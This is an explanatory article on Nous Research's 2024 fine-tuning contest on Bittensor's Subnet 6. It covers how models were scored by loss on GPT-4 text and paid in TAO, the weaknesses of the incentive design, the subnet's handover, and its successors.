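# Nous Research's fine-tuning subnet on Bittensor

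## Nous Research, Bittensor and the reasons for the subnet

Subnet 6 was a contest for fine-tuned language models. Nous Research, a small American developer of open AI models, opened it in January 2024 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for AI work. Contestants took a model that anyone could download, trained it a little further and put the result online. Other participants measured how well each model predicted fresh text from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the network paid the contestants whose models did best. By September 2024 another project held the subnet's slot on Bittensor, and Nous was working on ways to train models jointly over the internet.

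Bittensor calls each of its markets a subnet and gives it a number. In each subnet, people called miners do the task and people called validators score the miners. On Subnet 6, mining meant submitting a model.

### Nous Research before the subnet

Nous started as a hobby, as co-founder Karan Malhotra recounted in *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs*, a February 2024 episode of the podcast Practical AI. Malhotra began by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with freely available code, to write like Poe and Lovecraft. When OpenAI kept its next model closed, enthusiasts moved to open substitutes, and in 2023 to Llama, a much better model from Meta. That March, a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of Llama trained on answers from an OpenAI model. Malhotra guessed that answers from GPT-4 alone would work better, and found that a Twitter user called Teknium was already collecting them. They pooled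 their data. Malhotra called their first joint model "okay", and the next one became the first Hermes, the series Nous became known for.

They had released it under the name Nous, from the Greek word for intellect, which they used as a label for fun projects. Strangers began asking to join the organization, which had only two members, and a private Discord server grew to about 40 volunteers. Jeffrey Quesnelle came through Reddit, after posting a technique that let Llama handle texts twice as long as any it had seen in training. Quesnelle recalls in *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025) that Teknium then sent an invitation to the server, where many of the best-known people in open AI were already talking.

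Accounts differ on the founding year. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* gives 2023 and names Quesnelle, Malhotra, Teknium and Shivani Mitra as founders. In *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, Schwartz (2025) reports that Malhotra gave the year as 2022. The later date fits the name better, since the first Hermes drew on Llama and Alpaca, both from 2023. By the week of the subnet's launch, Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger outside the group, had written in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* that the models had an excellent reputation and often ranked high on leaderboards.

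The volunteers had also just become a company. Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a seed round on January 10, 2024, according to CypherHunter. The investment firms Distributed Global and OSS Capital led the round, and individuals such as the crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan contributed smaller sums. Later seed money brought the total to about $20 million, according to Schwartz, who lists North Island Ventures and Delphi Ventures among the backers.

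OSS Capital, one of the two lead investors, also had a stake in Bittensor by October 2024. Its website, *OSSC for an open future*, then listed both Nous Research and Bittensor in the firm's portfolio, and one partner, Sami Kassab, had Bittensor in his job title. It is unclear whether the firm already held TAO in January 2024 or had any say in where Nous built its contest.

### Fine-tuning and loss

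A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text measures how badly it did this. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss at that position is −ln p. That comes to zero when the model was certain and right, about 0.69 when it gave the token an even chance, and about 4.6 when it gave it one chance in a hundred. The loss on a text of n tokens is the average:

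L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Lower is better. A model with an average loss of 2 is roughly as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Training uses the same number, the loss. The software computes the loss on a passage, works out how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect it, adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next passage. Developers first train a model this way on a large part of the internet, which only big companies can afford. Fine-tuning continues the process on the finished model with a much smaller, chosen set of texts. Nous's volunteers mostly had laptops or a single gaming graphics card, which limited them to fine-tuning.

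They chose mostly synthetic data, meaning text generated by another AI model. Malhotra recalled that the first Hermes used somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, each pairing an instruction with GPT-4's answer. He compared the method to asking an engineer with fifteen years of study to teach a beginner only the parts that matter. A small model trained on a large model's condensed answers gains some of the large model's ability without going through the same training.

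Subnet 6 invited strangers to bring a small open model closer to GPT-4, as Nous had been doing since the first Hermes. It also added financial rewards to this work, though Nous had been wary of making money from it. In a Practical AI interview released a week after the subnet's launch, Malhotra advised against selling models trained on GPT-4's answers, out of respect for OpenAI's terms of use, and stressed that Nous gave its own away. He did not mention the subnet. The best miners' models on Subnet 6 were also free to download, but their makers earned a tradable token for them.

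### How Bittensor pays for work

According to Fortune (2024), a former Google engineer started Bittensor in 2019, and its network launched in 2021. Fortune reported in April 2024 that two of its backers, the crypto conglomerate Digital Currency Group and the investment fund dao5, held about $100 million and $50 million in TAO respectively, citing an unnamed source for both figures.

Miners were paid from emissions, the new TAO that Bittensor creates and distributes on a fixed schedule, rather than by customers. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) gives the rate until December 2025 as one TAO per block, with a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 TAO a day for the whole network.

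In early 2024 a committee decided what share of Bittensor's emissions each subnet received. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe it as the 64 validators with the most stake, meaning the TAO that a validator and its supporters have locked up. The shares could be very uneven. According to episode notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Bittensor Guru*, Subnet 8, a contest in predicting financial prices, received nearly 11 percent of all emissions in early January 2024, or a little under 800 TAO a day.

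A new subnet therefore had to win over a few dozen large holders before its miners could earn much. One of them was the host of *Bittensor Guru*, who ran a validator backed by nearly 400,000 TAO, 7.5 percent of the network by the podcast's count. On 4 February 2024, less than a week after the launch, the notes for a new episode described Nous's subnet as "leading the charge" on Bittensor. Dynamic TAO, a proposal to replace the committee with a market, was already circulating in January 2024. It took effect only in February 2025, so Subnet 6 operated under the committee system for the whole time Nous ran it.

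Each subnet's emissions were divided in fixed shares, with 41 percent going to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the subnet's owner. The owner of a subnet that received as much as Subnet 8 would have collected about 140 TAO a day. Nous owned Subnet 6 and wrote its rules, so it earned income from the contest and also had a use for it.

Each miner's reward depended on Yuma Consensus, Bittensor's rule for combining the validators' opinions. Each validator reports a list of scores for the miners. Bittensor calls these scores weights, but they are unrelated to the parameters inside a model, which are also often called weights. Every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes, the blockchain collects the latest lists. For each miner, it finds the stake-weighted median score, lowers any higher score to that median, and averages the resulting scores in proportion to stake.

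Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.3, because the validators at or below that score and the validators at or above it each hold more than half the stake. The rule cuts the third validator's score to 0.3, which lowers the miner's combined score from 0.41 to 0.26. A validator who inflates a friend's score therefore helps the friend very little unless validators with about half the stake join in. The rule also pays validators more when their scores agree with the majority's.

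All of this depends on stake being spread widely enough that no small group holds half, and Lui and Sun found that it was not. In daily records for 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake in the median subnet. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could together have formed a majority of the stake. Rewards also tracked stake far more closely than performance. For miners, the correlation with reward was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and 0.1 to 0.3 for performance.

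Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI. Their second finding is weaker than it looks because they measure a miner's performance by a "trust" score, which reflects agreement among validators, not the quality of the miner's work. The concentration of stake is harder to dispute, and it meant a few large holders could influence both a subnet's budget and the scores within it.

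### The launch and the case against public benchmarks

Nous Research's list of releases dates the subnet to 29 January 2024 and describes it as "Evals on-chain" (evals are tests of a model). Quesnelle started the code for a public leaderboard the same day, according to the history of a copy of Hugging Face's *finetuning_subnet_leaderboard* (2024). Most developers of open models publish their work on the Hugging Face website, which already ran the rankings that Nous wanted to improve on.

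The crypto outlet ChainCatcher published Nous's reasoning a day later in *The open-source AI research organization Nous Research announced...* (2024). Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with public answers. A developer can train a model on those answers, either deliberately or because they were in text collected from the web, and the model will then score well by recall. Nous argued that such scores hide what models can do and lead developers to chase scores. When the first Hermes did well, people told its makers that they must have trained on the benchmarks, and Malhotra answered that they had not known what benchmarks were.

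The remedy was to test models on text generated shortly before the evaluation. Another Bittensor subnet, Cortex.t, kept generating new text with GPT-4, and validators on Subnet 6 used that text to score the miners' models. Bittensor's documentation page *Subnet 6* (2024) describes the subnet as the first continuous fine-tuning benchmark, with new data every day, and the first Bittensor subnet to use another subnet's data.

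The argument is sound against memorization, because nobody can train on a passage that GPT-4 has not yet written. But a miner could still collect plenty of earlier GPT-4 text and train a model on it. The model would then learn patterns common in the test passages without seeing the passages themselves. Nous would not have called this cheating, since it was paying for models that had learned those patterns.

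A model that predicts GPT-4's text well is not necessarily a better model. ChainCatcher reported that the subnet aimed to find the model closest to GPT-4's performance and to reward models that truly meet users' needs. Loss on GPT-4's text is relevant to the first aim but only loosely related to the second. It measures how well a model predicts GPT-4's wording, so a model that would have given the same correct answer in different words can score worse than one that has picked up GPT-4's phrasing. At the start of 2024, GPT-4 was well ahead of any open model, so imitating it was a reasonable proxy for quality. It would become a worse proxy as open models caught up.

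Quesnelle made the case at greater length on the Delphi podcast, in an episode that Metacast's *Nous Research* (2024) dates to 30 March. According to the host's published summary, *Nous Research* (Shaughnessy, 2024), Quesnelle described problems with Hugging Face's rankings and the need for a more reliable and "commercially viable" one. The goal was to approximate the best closed models and give people a reason to build good open ones. The summary names both Anthropic's Claude and GPT-4 as sources of test text, whereas the launch report and the leaderboard's premise involved only GPT-4. Delphi was not a disinterested host, since its venture arm either was already a seed investor in Nous or later became one, and the episode carried a notice that Delphi's people might own tokens mentioned in it.

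### Plans for decentralized training

Bittensor's developers saw the subnet as part of their wider plans, and on 1 February 2024 they held a community session about it. According to the invitation on their Discord server, reproduced in DePIN Hub's *TGIFT* (2024), the session would cover the subnet's design and future and take questions on how it connected with "our plans for decentralized training and decentralized AI ownership". Because the message was posted on Bittensor's own server, "our" most likely means Bittensor's developers rather than Nous. No recording or first-hand summary of the session has been found, so it is unknown what Nous promised there, if anything.

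Nous did have its own interest in decentralized training. In the 2025 interview, Quesnelle said that every fine-tuner depended on a big company giving away a base model, and that Nous had worried about what would happen if Meta stopped. Nous therefore developed a way to train base models on scattered machines, which took about a year of research. It published its first report on the method, DisTrO, in August 2024, so the work had probably begun before the subnet opened.

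Malhotra told Schwartz that the founders were "crypto native" but hesitated to add a blockchain element until the research on distributed training had succeeded. Yet in January 2024 they were already paying people through a blockchain, on the subnet. Perhaps they hesitated only to build their own crypto system, since Bittensor let Nous try token rewards without issuing a token or running a blockchain.

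## How the subnet scored and paid for models

### From training to payment

Miners on Subnet 6 trained models privately, on their own hardware and with any data they liked, then uploaded those that were good enough to public pages on Hugging Face. The contest's software could handle both the training and the uploading. *Miner*, the setup guide in a modified copy of Nous's code, recommends a graphics card with 48 GB of memory for models of 2 billion parameters and 80 GB for models of 7 billion. By default, the modified code tried twelve combinations of training settings, and it uploaded a model only if the average loss was low enough to meet a threshold the miner chose.

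The miner then recorded the model on Bittensor's blockchain. In the code of *Subnet 6 Leaderboard*, a copy of the contest's ranking page, the record contains the Hugging Face account, the model's name and exact version, a hash (a short fingerprint of the model) and the competition the model belongs to. The block containing the record set the model's submission date, which affected its score.

As of 1 March 2024, miners could enter Mistral-type models or Gemma, a small open model from Google. A model had to have fewer than 7 billion parameters, take up less than 15 GB and use its standard chat format, with sequences of at most 2,000 tokens. Each miner could have one model in the contest at a time and upload a new one at most once every 20 minutes.

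The parameter limit cannot have been strict, because one of the competitions was for Mistral 7B, which has 7.2 billion parameters according to *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a related subnet. The 15 GB limit fits better, since a model of that size takes up about 14.4 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. Nous Research gives a size of 14.49 for one of its own models based on Mistral 7B.

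Validators read the records, downloaded the models and measured each model's loss on text generated by GPT-4. They could do this at any time, so miners did not have to stay online. Validators reported their scores, Yuma Consensus combined them, and the network paid the miners in TAO. A model kept earning as long as it kept winning, but if validators marked it as stale, its maker had to submit a new version. The ranking page showed each model's expected daily pay in TAO and in dollars.

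### Where the GPT-4 text came from

The test text came from Cortex.t, Bittensor's Subnet 18. Bittensor's *Subnet 18* describes it as a service that gave app developers reliable text and image responses. It also produced synthetic data, and its miners needed little computing power because they bought the answers from AI companies. According to *Cortex.t Subnet*, a copy of the project's own description from about spring 2024, both miners and validators needed a working OpenAI key to run, and their main cost was fees for model requests.

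Cortex.t fed earlier answers back into the system to create new prompts. Its developers compared this to WizardLM, a Microsoft project in which a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder or more varied ones. The prompts and answers went into an archive on Weights & Biases, a website for logging machine-learning experiments. The data suited Nous's contest because the developers intended it for distillation, or training a small model to behave like a large one.

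By spring 2024 Cortex.t also required keys for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3, which may explain why the Delphi podcast's summary named Claude as well as GPT-4. The arrangement left Nous dependent on Cortex.t to police its miners. A Cortex.t miner could save money by answering with a cheaper model, and if nobody noticed, Subnet 6 would have rewarded people for imitating the wrong model.

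### Why different tokenizers needed separate competitions

The subnet started with a single ranking. On 26 February 2024, Quesnelle updated the ranking page to cover several competitions and added one for Gemma 2B, according to the change log on Hugging Face. Mistral and Gemma have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so their average losses can't be compared directly.

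Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 120 tokens and another cuts it into 150. Two models, one with each tokenizer, assign the passage the same probability, so both have the same total loss, say 180. The first model's average loss per token is 180/120 = 1.5 and the second's is 180/150 = 1.2, so the second looks 20 percent better even though it predicted the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the problem, but there is no sign that Subnet 6 did this.

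### Head-to-head scoring

No copy of Nous's own validator guide or its file of constants has turned up, so the details below come from two related subnets. Subnet 9, which paid for models trained from scratch, had started in November 2023. Nous evidently adapted its code, since the sample program in the miners' guide still imports a module called "pretrain". Subnet 37 was a later fine-tuning contest. *Validator*, the guide for Subnet 9, and Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Validating Setup Guide* contain nearly the same pseudocode. (Macrocosmos is a company that builds and runs subnets.)

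Both versions compare models in pairs, and the ranking page for Subnet 6 likewise promised TAO to the models with the best "head-to-head loss". It is therefore fairly safe to infer that Subnet 6 used pairwise comparisons. The rest of the procedure is probably similar, but the numbers Nous chose are unknown. On Subnet 9, a validator worked as follows:

1. It took a random sample of test text and divided it into batches.
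2. It computed every model's loss on every batch.
3. It compared each pair of models on each batch. The model with the lower loss won, but a newer model had to win by a margin called epsilon (ε). If the older model's loss was L_old, the newer one won only if L_new < (1 − ε) × L_old.
4. It divided each model's wins by the total number of wins, which gave that model's share, s.
5. It turned the shares into weights with a formula called softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them:

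weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and a lower temperature gives more of the weight to the leading model. According to Macrocosmos and Taoverse's paper, Subnet 9 used a temperature of 0.01, which gave the best model 96 percent of the weight. The designers wanted a steep reward because people mostly want to use the leading models. They also preferred a small group of committed miners to a large group of casual ones.

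In August 2024, Subnet 9's epsilon was 0.5 percent. Macrocosmos and colleagues applied it to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A 0.5 percent cut in perplexity equals a drop of about 0.005 in the loss, whatever the starting loss. Their validators also rejected models with highly repetitive output, and averaged new weights with earlier ones so that pay changed more gradually.

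### A worked example

The following hypothetical example applies an epsilon of 1 percent directly to the loss and uses a temperature of 0.04. Model A is the oldest, B is a later copy of A, and C is a newer model that is slightly better than both.

| Model | Loss, batch 1 | Loss, batch 2 | Wins | Share of wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 1.000 | 1.200 | 3 | 0.50 | 98% |
| B (copy of A) | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.02% |
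| C (newest) | 0.985 | 1.195 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.5% |

The validator reduces A's losses by 1 percent, to 0.990 and 1.188, when comparing A with B or C. A wins both batches against B. Against C, A loses the first batch, because C's loss of 0.985 is below 0.990, but wins the second, because C's loss of 1.195 is above 1.188. B is also older than C, so it gets the same percentage reduction and also wins one batch and loses one against C.

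C has a lower loss than A on both batches but gets almost none of the weight. Its average loss is about 0.9 percent below A's, just short of the 1 percent margin. If C had beaten A by more than 1 percent on both batches, it would have won all four of its comparisons and received more than 99.9 percent of the weight.

Suppose the subnet received 1 percent of Bittensor's emissions, or 72 TAO a day, and ran only this competition. The miners' 41 percent would come to about 29.5 TAO a day. A's maker would get about 29 of that, and C's maker would get less than half a TAO.

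Unlike the pseudocode, Macrocosmos and colleagues divide a model's wins by the number of comparisons it took part in, which gives A 3/4, C 2/4 and B 1/4. A then gets about 99.8 percent of the weight. The difference hardly matters with three models, but it grows with the number of entrants. If a hundred models form a strict ranking, the best one has only 2 percent of all wins, and the pseudocode would give it about 1.3 percent of the weight at a temperature of 0.04. Their formula would give it about 22 percent, or 64 percent at 0.01. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, because it would spread the money almost evenly among many entrants.

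### What loss on GPT-4's text measures

The average loss on GPT-4's text has two parts. Let P(x) be the probability that GPT-4 gives answer x to a prompt, and Q(x) the probability that the miner's model assigns to the same answer. Then:

expected loss = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The first part is GPT-4's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. It is the same for every miner, even one whose model copies GPT-4 perfectly. The second part is the divergence between GPT-4 and the miner's model, which is zero only if the two assign the same probability to every answer. Miners can lower only the second part, so they earn more by matching GPT-4 more closely, including its errors and habits of phrasing.

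Distillation has the same target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes classic distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's full list of probabilities, from the looser current meaning, which is training on text that a stronger model generated. Subnet 6 used only text, so validators saw which tokens GPT-4 produced but not the probabilities of the alternatives, and they needed many samples to estimate the divergence well.

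Suppose GPT-4 starts 60 percent of its answers with "Certainly", and two models are identical except that one gives that opening a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.05. The second model's expected loss on the opening is higher by about 1.14. Over a 200-token answer, this adds roughly 0.006 to its average loss, which is more than the 0.005 margin that Subnet 9 required for a new model to count as better. A miner could therefore overtake the leader on such a test just by training a model to match how often GPT-4 opens with "Certainly".

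The score is also a poor measure of how a model behaves when it generates its own text. At each position, the validator gives the model everything GPT-4 has written so far and measures how well it predicts the next token, whereas a chatbot answering a user has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes.

The measure still has good reasons behind it. It takes little compute, needs no human judge, and draws on thousands of predictions per test, enough to reveal small differences between models. When GPT-4 was far ahead of open models, lower loss would usually have come with better answers too. The measure was weakest near the top of the ranking, where miners competed over differences of about 1 percent.

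### Training on the test stream

Miners were free to train on earlier text from Cortex.t, and the modified copy of the miners' software has an option to fetch it directly.

If validators tested a new model on text already in the archive, a miner could have trained the model on those exact passages before uploading it. The protection against memorization works only if the test text is newer than the model or the archive is too large to memorize. It is unknown whether Nous's validators checked the dates. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism*, the successor subnet later delayed the testing of new submissions so that miners could not exploit advance knowledge of the test data.

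The designers of Subnet 9 relied on the size of the dataset to prevent overfitting. Miners knew that the test text came from FineWeb Edu, a huge public collection of web pages, but not which pages a validator would pick. Macrocosmos and colleagues report that the winning models also did well on data that miners were not training for, which they take as evidence against overfitting.

Their own results only partly support this. The best model of about 700 million parameters beat GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model of similar size, on all three test collections. The best 7-billion-parameter model beat Falcon 7B, a state-backed open model, on FineWeb Edu, with a perplexity of 8.6 against 9.9, but did worse on the other two collections, with 7.1 against 6.6 and 13.6 against 11.1. The miners had probably not memorized anything, but their model was better than Falcon only on the kind of text that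 earned them money. Subnet 6 drew its test text from a narrower source, so specialization was at least as likely there.

*Gradients* (2025) describes a later fine-tuning subnet on Bittensor that hides its test data instead. The subnet gives each language-model task to 10 to 20 miners, who choose their own training methods, and scores their models on held-out data and synthetic benchmarks.

### Copying, hoarding and duplicate entries

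Every model in the contest was public, so the easiest way to enter was to upload someone else's. Epsilon made an unchanged copy almost worthless, as B's weight of 0.02 percent shows, but it did not stop a miner from downloading the leading model, training it a little further and taking nearly the whole reward. The miners' software had an option to start from the current best model.

The designers of Subnet 9 wanted miners to copy each other. According to *Validator*, miners "can and should copy other miners", but a copy will win less often than the original until its miner reduces the loss by epsilon. Macrocosmos and colleagues call the practice rebasing. In their view, it lets miners build on each other's work, spares newcomers from starting from scratch and prevents anyone from gaining an unbeatable lead with a private model.

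The drawback is that a miner's pay can have little to do with how much they improved the model. Suppose one miner lowers the best loss from 2.00 to 1.50, and another downloads that model and reaches 1.48. With an epsilon of 1 percent, the second miner only has to get below 1.485, so they receive almost all the pay from then on after contributing 4 percent of the total improvement. The first miner keeps only what they had earned before that.

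This gives the leader a reason to hold back, because a miner who is already collecting the reward gains nothing by publishing a better model and would only help competitors. Macrocosmos and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategy is to keep several improved models in reserve, and call this a design flaw. Their remedy was an epsilon that shrinks over time, which makes waiting riskier for the leader. In August 2024 they also started a parallel competition with an epsilon of 0.1 percent to see which margin worked better. There is no evidence that Nous tried either change.

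Miners can also sabotage their own public models by rescaling some of the parameters, so that a model answers normally but breaks down when someone tries to train it further. Epsilon does not protect against this. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37* promised to bar such models from the successor and cited the experience of Subnet 6 in general terms, but it is unclear whether anyone had used the trick there.

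Duplicate entries are a further weakness. In the worked example, B is a copy of A. Without B, A and C would have one win each and would split the reward equally. The copy gives A two extra wins and C only one, which raises A's weight from 50 to 98 percent. A's maker could therefore gain by registering a second time and uploading a trivially altered copy before C appeared. To take the lead, a challenger has to win more than half of the batches against A if there are no copies, more than two-thirds if there is one, and more than six-sevenths if there are five.

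Running copies of a model on extra miners can help protect that model, although the copies earn almost nothing. Macrocosmos and colleagues argue that running several miners brings no advantage because only one model can win, but this is true only for the copies. There is no record of miners on Subnet 6 using copies this way, and a challenger with a clear lead on every batch would still win.

### Reliance on a closed model

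OpenAI had no part in the contest but could have stopped it by closing the accounts of Cortex.t's miners or raising its prices sharply, since either could have left Subnet 6 without test text. There is no known reply from Nous to this concern. Cortex.t later used Google and Anthropic models as well, which made it less dependent on OpenAI but still reliant on closed models.

A change to GPT-4 would also have affected the scores. This did not matter when comparing models within one round of testing, since all were tested on the same text. But over several months, a falling loss could mean either that miners' models had improved or that GPT-4's answers had become more predictable, because the loss includes the entropy of GPT-4's answers. Telling these apart would have required testing old and new models on the same text.

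The choice of GPT-4 also limited what the contest could produce. A model that answered better than GPT-4 would lose to one that imitated it exactly, so the best possible result was a free copy of a product OpenAI already sold.

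## What the subnet produced and how it ended

### The contest from January to May 2024

Quesnelle spent the first days of the contest repairing its ranking page. The change log on Hugging Face lists ten edits on 29 and 30 January 2024, eight by Quesnelle and two by Teknium. One edit stopped the page from failing when a model's loss was infinite. Quesnelle added figures on the validators on 3 February, then each model's perplexity and a sample of its answers on 6 February. Miners had started to arrive by then, and tomaszki's *nous-twelve*, a Llama-type model, went online on 4 February.

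Quesnelle's last edit in the log, on 4 March, was a fix for the new set of competitions. The later edits are probably not Nous's, because the log belongs to a copy of the page and a user called echoctx made the changes of 13, 27 and 28 March. The copy belongs to 0x9, an account with a single member, presumably echoctx, who also uploaded models with names like nous-2b-01 and nous-7b-01 in March and April. Echoctx appears to have been a miner maintaining a scoreboard for a contest they were in. Nous may have continued to edit its own page.

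The competitions changed during the spring. 0x9's *Subnet 6 Leaderboard (with Cortex Foundation validator/subtensor)* has one tab for Mistral 7B and another for Stability AI's small model StableLM 2B. Gemma 2B, which Quesnelle had added on 26 February, is no longer listed. 0x0mom's *nous_r8* is a StableLM model that was probably an entry.

Nous may have relaxed the size limits too. On 18 April a miner called himum published a model with 10.7 billion parameters, according to *himum/sn6_2m* (2024), a page from Featherless, a company that hosts open models. Himum published another with 8 billion on 22 April, according to Featherless' *himum/sn6_3l3* (2024). Both exceed the limit of 7 billion that applied on 1 March. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 21 GB and 16 GB, which is also more than the earlier maximum of 15 GB. Either Nous had raised the limits by then or himum never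 entered these models.

tau-vision's *sn6-finetune* (2024) went online on 23 April. The latest upload that has turned up is from a miner called zzttbrdd, on 8 May, almost certainly of the same year.

### What the miners made

Miners uploaded many models but described almost none of them. zzttbrdd's account alone held 59, and the ten newest all had names beginning with "sn6". deepnet's *Subnet6Model3* went through 35 revisions.

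Some entries needed no training at all. Sumail's *Golden_Waves01_2b* is a merge, a model made by blending the parameters of two existing ones. Both of its parents, nous_nb00 and zzttbrdd's sn6_02g, have names that suggest they were made for the subnet. Sumail used a method called SLERP (spherical linear interpolation). If a and b are matching blocks of parameters from the two models and θ is the angle between them, the merged block is:

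slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · a + sin(tθ) · b] / sin θ

The result is a when t = 0 and b when t = 1. Sumail varied t through the model's 18 layers. The attention blocks, which relate each token to earlier ones, come entirely from nous_nb00 at the bottom of the model and entirely from sn6_02g at the top. The other main type of block follows the opposite pattern, and everything else is an even mix. Such recipes aren't based on theory. People try several and keep the one that scores best, which suits a contest that ranks models on a single number.

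The merge is also direct evidence that miners built on each other's public models. It is unclear how much they gained by doing so, because no miner's losses seem to have survived. The ranking page didn't store scores but fetched them from the validator's online log each time it loaded, and 0x9's copy later stopped working. The models' own pages contain little information. The description file for echoctx's *nous-subnet1* is 21 bytes long, enough for three or four words, and himum's two models have only automatically generated descriptions with the details left blank.

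Nobody outside the contest seems to have published an evaluation of any miner's model, such as its score on a standard benchmark, although several of the models stayed online for more than a year. Without such evaluations, there is no way to tell whether the payments produced better models or only models that were better at predicting GPT-4's wording.

Few people seem to have used the models. Hugging Face counted 8 to 18 recent downloads for each of zzttbrdd's ten newest models and 4 in a month for Sumail's merge. These snapshots were probably taken after the contest, so they don't cover the period when validators were downloading entries.

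Nous does not seem to have used the miners' models in its own products. In the six weeks after the launch it released three models with 7 billion parameters, the main size in the contest, and in June it released two larger Hermes models. The list of releases from Nous Research credits none of these to a miner. Each entry is only one line long, so it could have left out a miner's contribution. But Nous had said the contest would find the best open models, so it had good reason to advertise any it used.

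### The handover to Infinite Games

Bittensor's documentation still listed Nous as the owner of Subnet 6 on 17 April 2024. By the week of 8 September, the slot belonged to Infinite Games, a forecasting project, according to the newsletter TAO Times (2024). It reported new features rather than a launch, so the project had probably held the slot for some time. If zzttbrdd's upload of 8 May was meant for Nous's contest, the handover happened between early May and early September.

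There is no record of whether Nous sold the slot, gave it away or lost it. Slots were limited at the time because the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, had capped subnets at 45. It raised the cap to 52 that same week in September.

No statement of the reason has turned up from Nous, the foundation or Infinite Games either. Nous published its first report on DisTrO on 26 August 2024, within or shortly after the likely period, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. Nous's list of releases, with entries up to August 2025, still includes the subnet and gives no end date.

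Infinite Games had been developing its contest while Nous's was running. Taostats' *testnet 101* (2024), last updated on 7 March, describes it on Bittensor's test network, where developers try out subnets before they go live. Miners gave probabilities for yes-or-no events from the betting site Polymarket, such as whether the crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried would get a life sentence. The penalty for a forecast p was (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an 80 percent forecast, the penalty was 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not.

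Forecasting was a new task for Subnet 6, but the developers still expected miners to use language models, according to a remark in *Infinite Games*, a copy of the project's code kept by the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasting also solves two of the problems Nous had faced, because nobody can train on the outcome of an event that has not happened, and no AI company has to supply the right answers. However, validators must wait for the event. One of the features announced in September was a question about whether the market's odds would move sharply within a set time, which can be settled sooner.

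Infinite Games became Numinous in late November 2025, according to Victor's *Bittensor Ecosystem Highlights of the Week*. Miners now submit forecasting agents, programs that research a question and produce a probability, for validators to run. TAO Daily's *How a Miner on Numinous (Bittensor Subnet 6) Outperforms Gemini* reports that one miner achieved 71.8 percent accuracy and a better record than Google's model. The claim covers only one of many miners, and the top performer in a large group usually benefits from some luck.

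### Pixel

Nous's code was public, and another group had adapted it before Nous left. PlixML's *Pixel Subnet* (2024) paid miners on Subnet 17 for fine-tuning diffusion models, which generate images. The test data came from Subnet 19, an image-generation market, just as Nous's had come from Cortex.t.

PlixML copied Nous's description almost word for word, including the claim to be the first Bittensor subnet to use another's data, which could not be true of both. The developers created the public code repository on 18 April 2024 and made their last change a week later. By September, TAO Times listed a project for generating 3D objects on Subnet 17, so Pixel had lasted less than five months there.

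### Subnet 37

The closest successor was Subnet 37, which Macrocosmos opened with a partner, Taoverse. It was running by October 2024. The two said they would learn from Subnet 6, clean up the code and build a live leaderboard. They also planned to connect Subnet 37 to other Bittensor subnets, so that one would collect data, another would train base models and Subnet 37 would fine-tune them.

At first the test was the same as Nous's, loss on fresh text from Cortex.t, according to Macrocosmos' *Finetuning Subnet*. Under the stated rules, rewards were more concentrated than under Nous, since only the top model in each competition earned anything.

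Macrocosmos later retired that competition and replaced it with a mix of four tasks, each worth part of the score. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Competitions* describes them:

- Multiple-choice questions modeled on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Another subnet generated new ones from Wikipedia.
- Sorting a list of words alphabetically.
- Loss on a small sample of FineWeb, the collection of web pages that Subnet 9 used.
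- Instructions modeled on IFEval, a benchmark in which each answer has to obey a list of rules.

Three of the four tasks have answers that a program can check, so sounding like GPT-4 doesn't improve a model's score on them. Macrocosmos partly returned to the benchmarks Nous had rejected, keeping their format but generating new questions. This deals with memorized answers without making imitation of GPT-4 the goal.

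The new tasks also made it easier to compare different kinds of models, because an answer can be marked right or wrong whatever tokenizer the model uses. A later competition for models with 8 billion parameters used the same four tasks and let miners choose any tokenizer. The loss on FineWeb depends on the tokenizer, so it would still have needed a correction, but Macrocosmos does not describe one.

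The next contest was to move back toward scoring models by their loss. *Live Competitions* lists it as planned for models of 3.2 to 3.4 billion parameters, scored on how well they predict written-out solutions to math and coding problems. Macrocosmos intended it only as a first round, to help it design later ones.

It is unclear whether Subnet 37 still runs as a fine-tuning contest. Learn Bittensor's *Finetuning*, an undated entry in a subnet directory, lists it as live, with no applications built on it. But Macrocosmos has removed its guide for the subnet's miners, and the site now points visitors to Subnets 1, 9 and 13. The company may have dropped the project, but no announcement has turned up.

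### Gradients

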